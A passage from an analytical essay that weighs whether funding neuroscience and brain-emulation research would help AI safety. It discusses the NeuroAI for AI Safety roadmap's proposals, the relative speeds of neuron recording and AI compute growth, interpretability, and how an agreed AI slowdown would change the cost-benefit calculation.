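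This meets the main requirement of differential development by seeking an input that the protective technology needs and the dangerous one doesn't. One objection is that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and anyone can use it once it is public. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts the connectomics argument only "a little bit". Critics also point out that AI safety researchers have often justified risky work by promising a small acceleration and a large gain in safety, and that funders have been bad at telling which promises to believe. Byrnes replies that a poor record is a reason to examine each case sceptically but doesn't settle the matter in advance.

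The assumption about what AGI will look like may matter more. Byrnes expects large language models to level off before they can transform the world, and brain-like systems to replace them. If today's models lead directly to AGI instead, developers may have no obvious place to put a circuit for compassion. Ten years of mapping would also be too slow if Legg's forecast is right.

A funder could reduce some of these problems by starting with the regions that matter most. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres, or a third of one per cent of the brain. Mapping it alone would cost far less than mapping a whole brain and would release very little data about the cortex. But its neurons exchange signals with cells outside it, and the map would leave out some of those cells.

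### A portfolio of projects

The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers a much wider range of approaches. It evaluates seven proposals and sorts them by how they might help: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean), assurance (checking that it does so), and simulation (copying the human mind with all its safety-relevant properties).

| Proposal | What it would use | Aim |
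|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Digital twins of sensory areas | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Connectomes and recordings of activity | Simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Models from cognitive science | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Brain recordings | Specification, robustness |
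| Infer the brain's reward and loss functions | Neural networks, behaviour and evolutionary comparisons | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Methods of analysis | Assurance |

An overview in the roadmap lists an eighth idea, a training curriculum modelled on evolution. The proposals range from methods of analysis, which need no new brain recordings, to a detailed model of a mammal's brain, which would need a whole connectome.

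The roadmap's stated priorities are to favour safety over capability, build better recording tools, develop theory and bring separate research communities together, and it recommends pursuing its proposals in parallel. It also says that even if brain research does little for AI safety, better tools would help patients and neuroscientists. That is a fair reason to fund the work, but the money should then come from a medical research budget, where the work would have to compete with other ways of helping patients.

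Speed is a serious problem for the whole portfolio. According to the roadmap, the number of neurons researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, the number of neurons would grow about twofold with electrodes and ninefold with imaging, while computing power would grow 64- to 1,000-fold. Much of the roadmap is therefore a case for spending more on tools immediately.

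The roadmap screens each proposal for its effect on AI capabilities. But its developers also see it as an advantage that progress in one area speeds up the others, which could work against the screening. For example, better recordings for a study of robustness could also help someone work out how the cortex learns. The roadmap's 15 contributors include people who work for organisations that build connectomes or fund neuroscience. They know the field well but also have a stake in its growth.

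Interpretability looks like the most promising option in the table for the next few years. Researchers can already use the methods on existing models, so p doesn't depend on a distant technology. The benefit may still be small. If a project has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points, it does more harm than good if it brings AGI forward by more than a day and a half. Since borrowed methods have had mixed results so far, a project that aims only to explain AI models better is easier to justify than one that also promises to improve them.

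### What an agreed slowdown would change

Emulation needs time more than anything else, so an agreement to slow AI down could change the answer. To estimate the value of a moratorium that begins after AGI, the memo assumes that it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If emulation takes T months and funding brings it forward by Δ months, the chance that the funding makes the difference is about:

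hΔ × e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this peaks at 0.9% when the moratorium lasts 12 months on average. It falls to about 0.2% if the average is ten years, because emulation would nearly always arrive in time without the extra money, or if the average is three months, because the agreement would usually collapse too early. The memo's figure of 0.3% is a compromise between these cases.

If AI development paused before AGI, from 2027 until the late 2040s, researchers could build a human emulation by Schons's date without any help from AGI. If that raised p from 5% to 50%, the longest acceptable speed-up under the break-even rule would rise from half a month to five months. But governments would have to keep to the agreement for 20 years, and for much longer if Schons's wider range is right.

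A pause could also make leaks from brain research more dangerous. AI companies now have many ways to improve their models, but under an agreement that restricted large training runs, a more efficient learning algorithm would be one of the few left, and a neuroscientist could discover it without breaking the rules. An agreement meant to last would therefore have to consider research on how the cortex learns as well as data centres. Studies of innate drives would benefit more from a pause, because they need years of animal experiments and their results would do little to help AI developers get around the restrictions.
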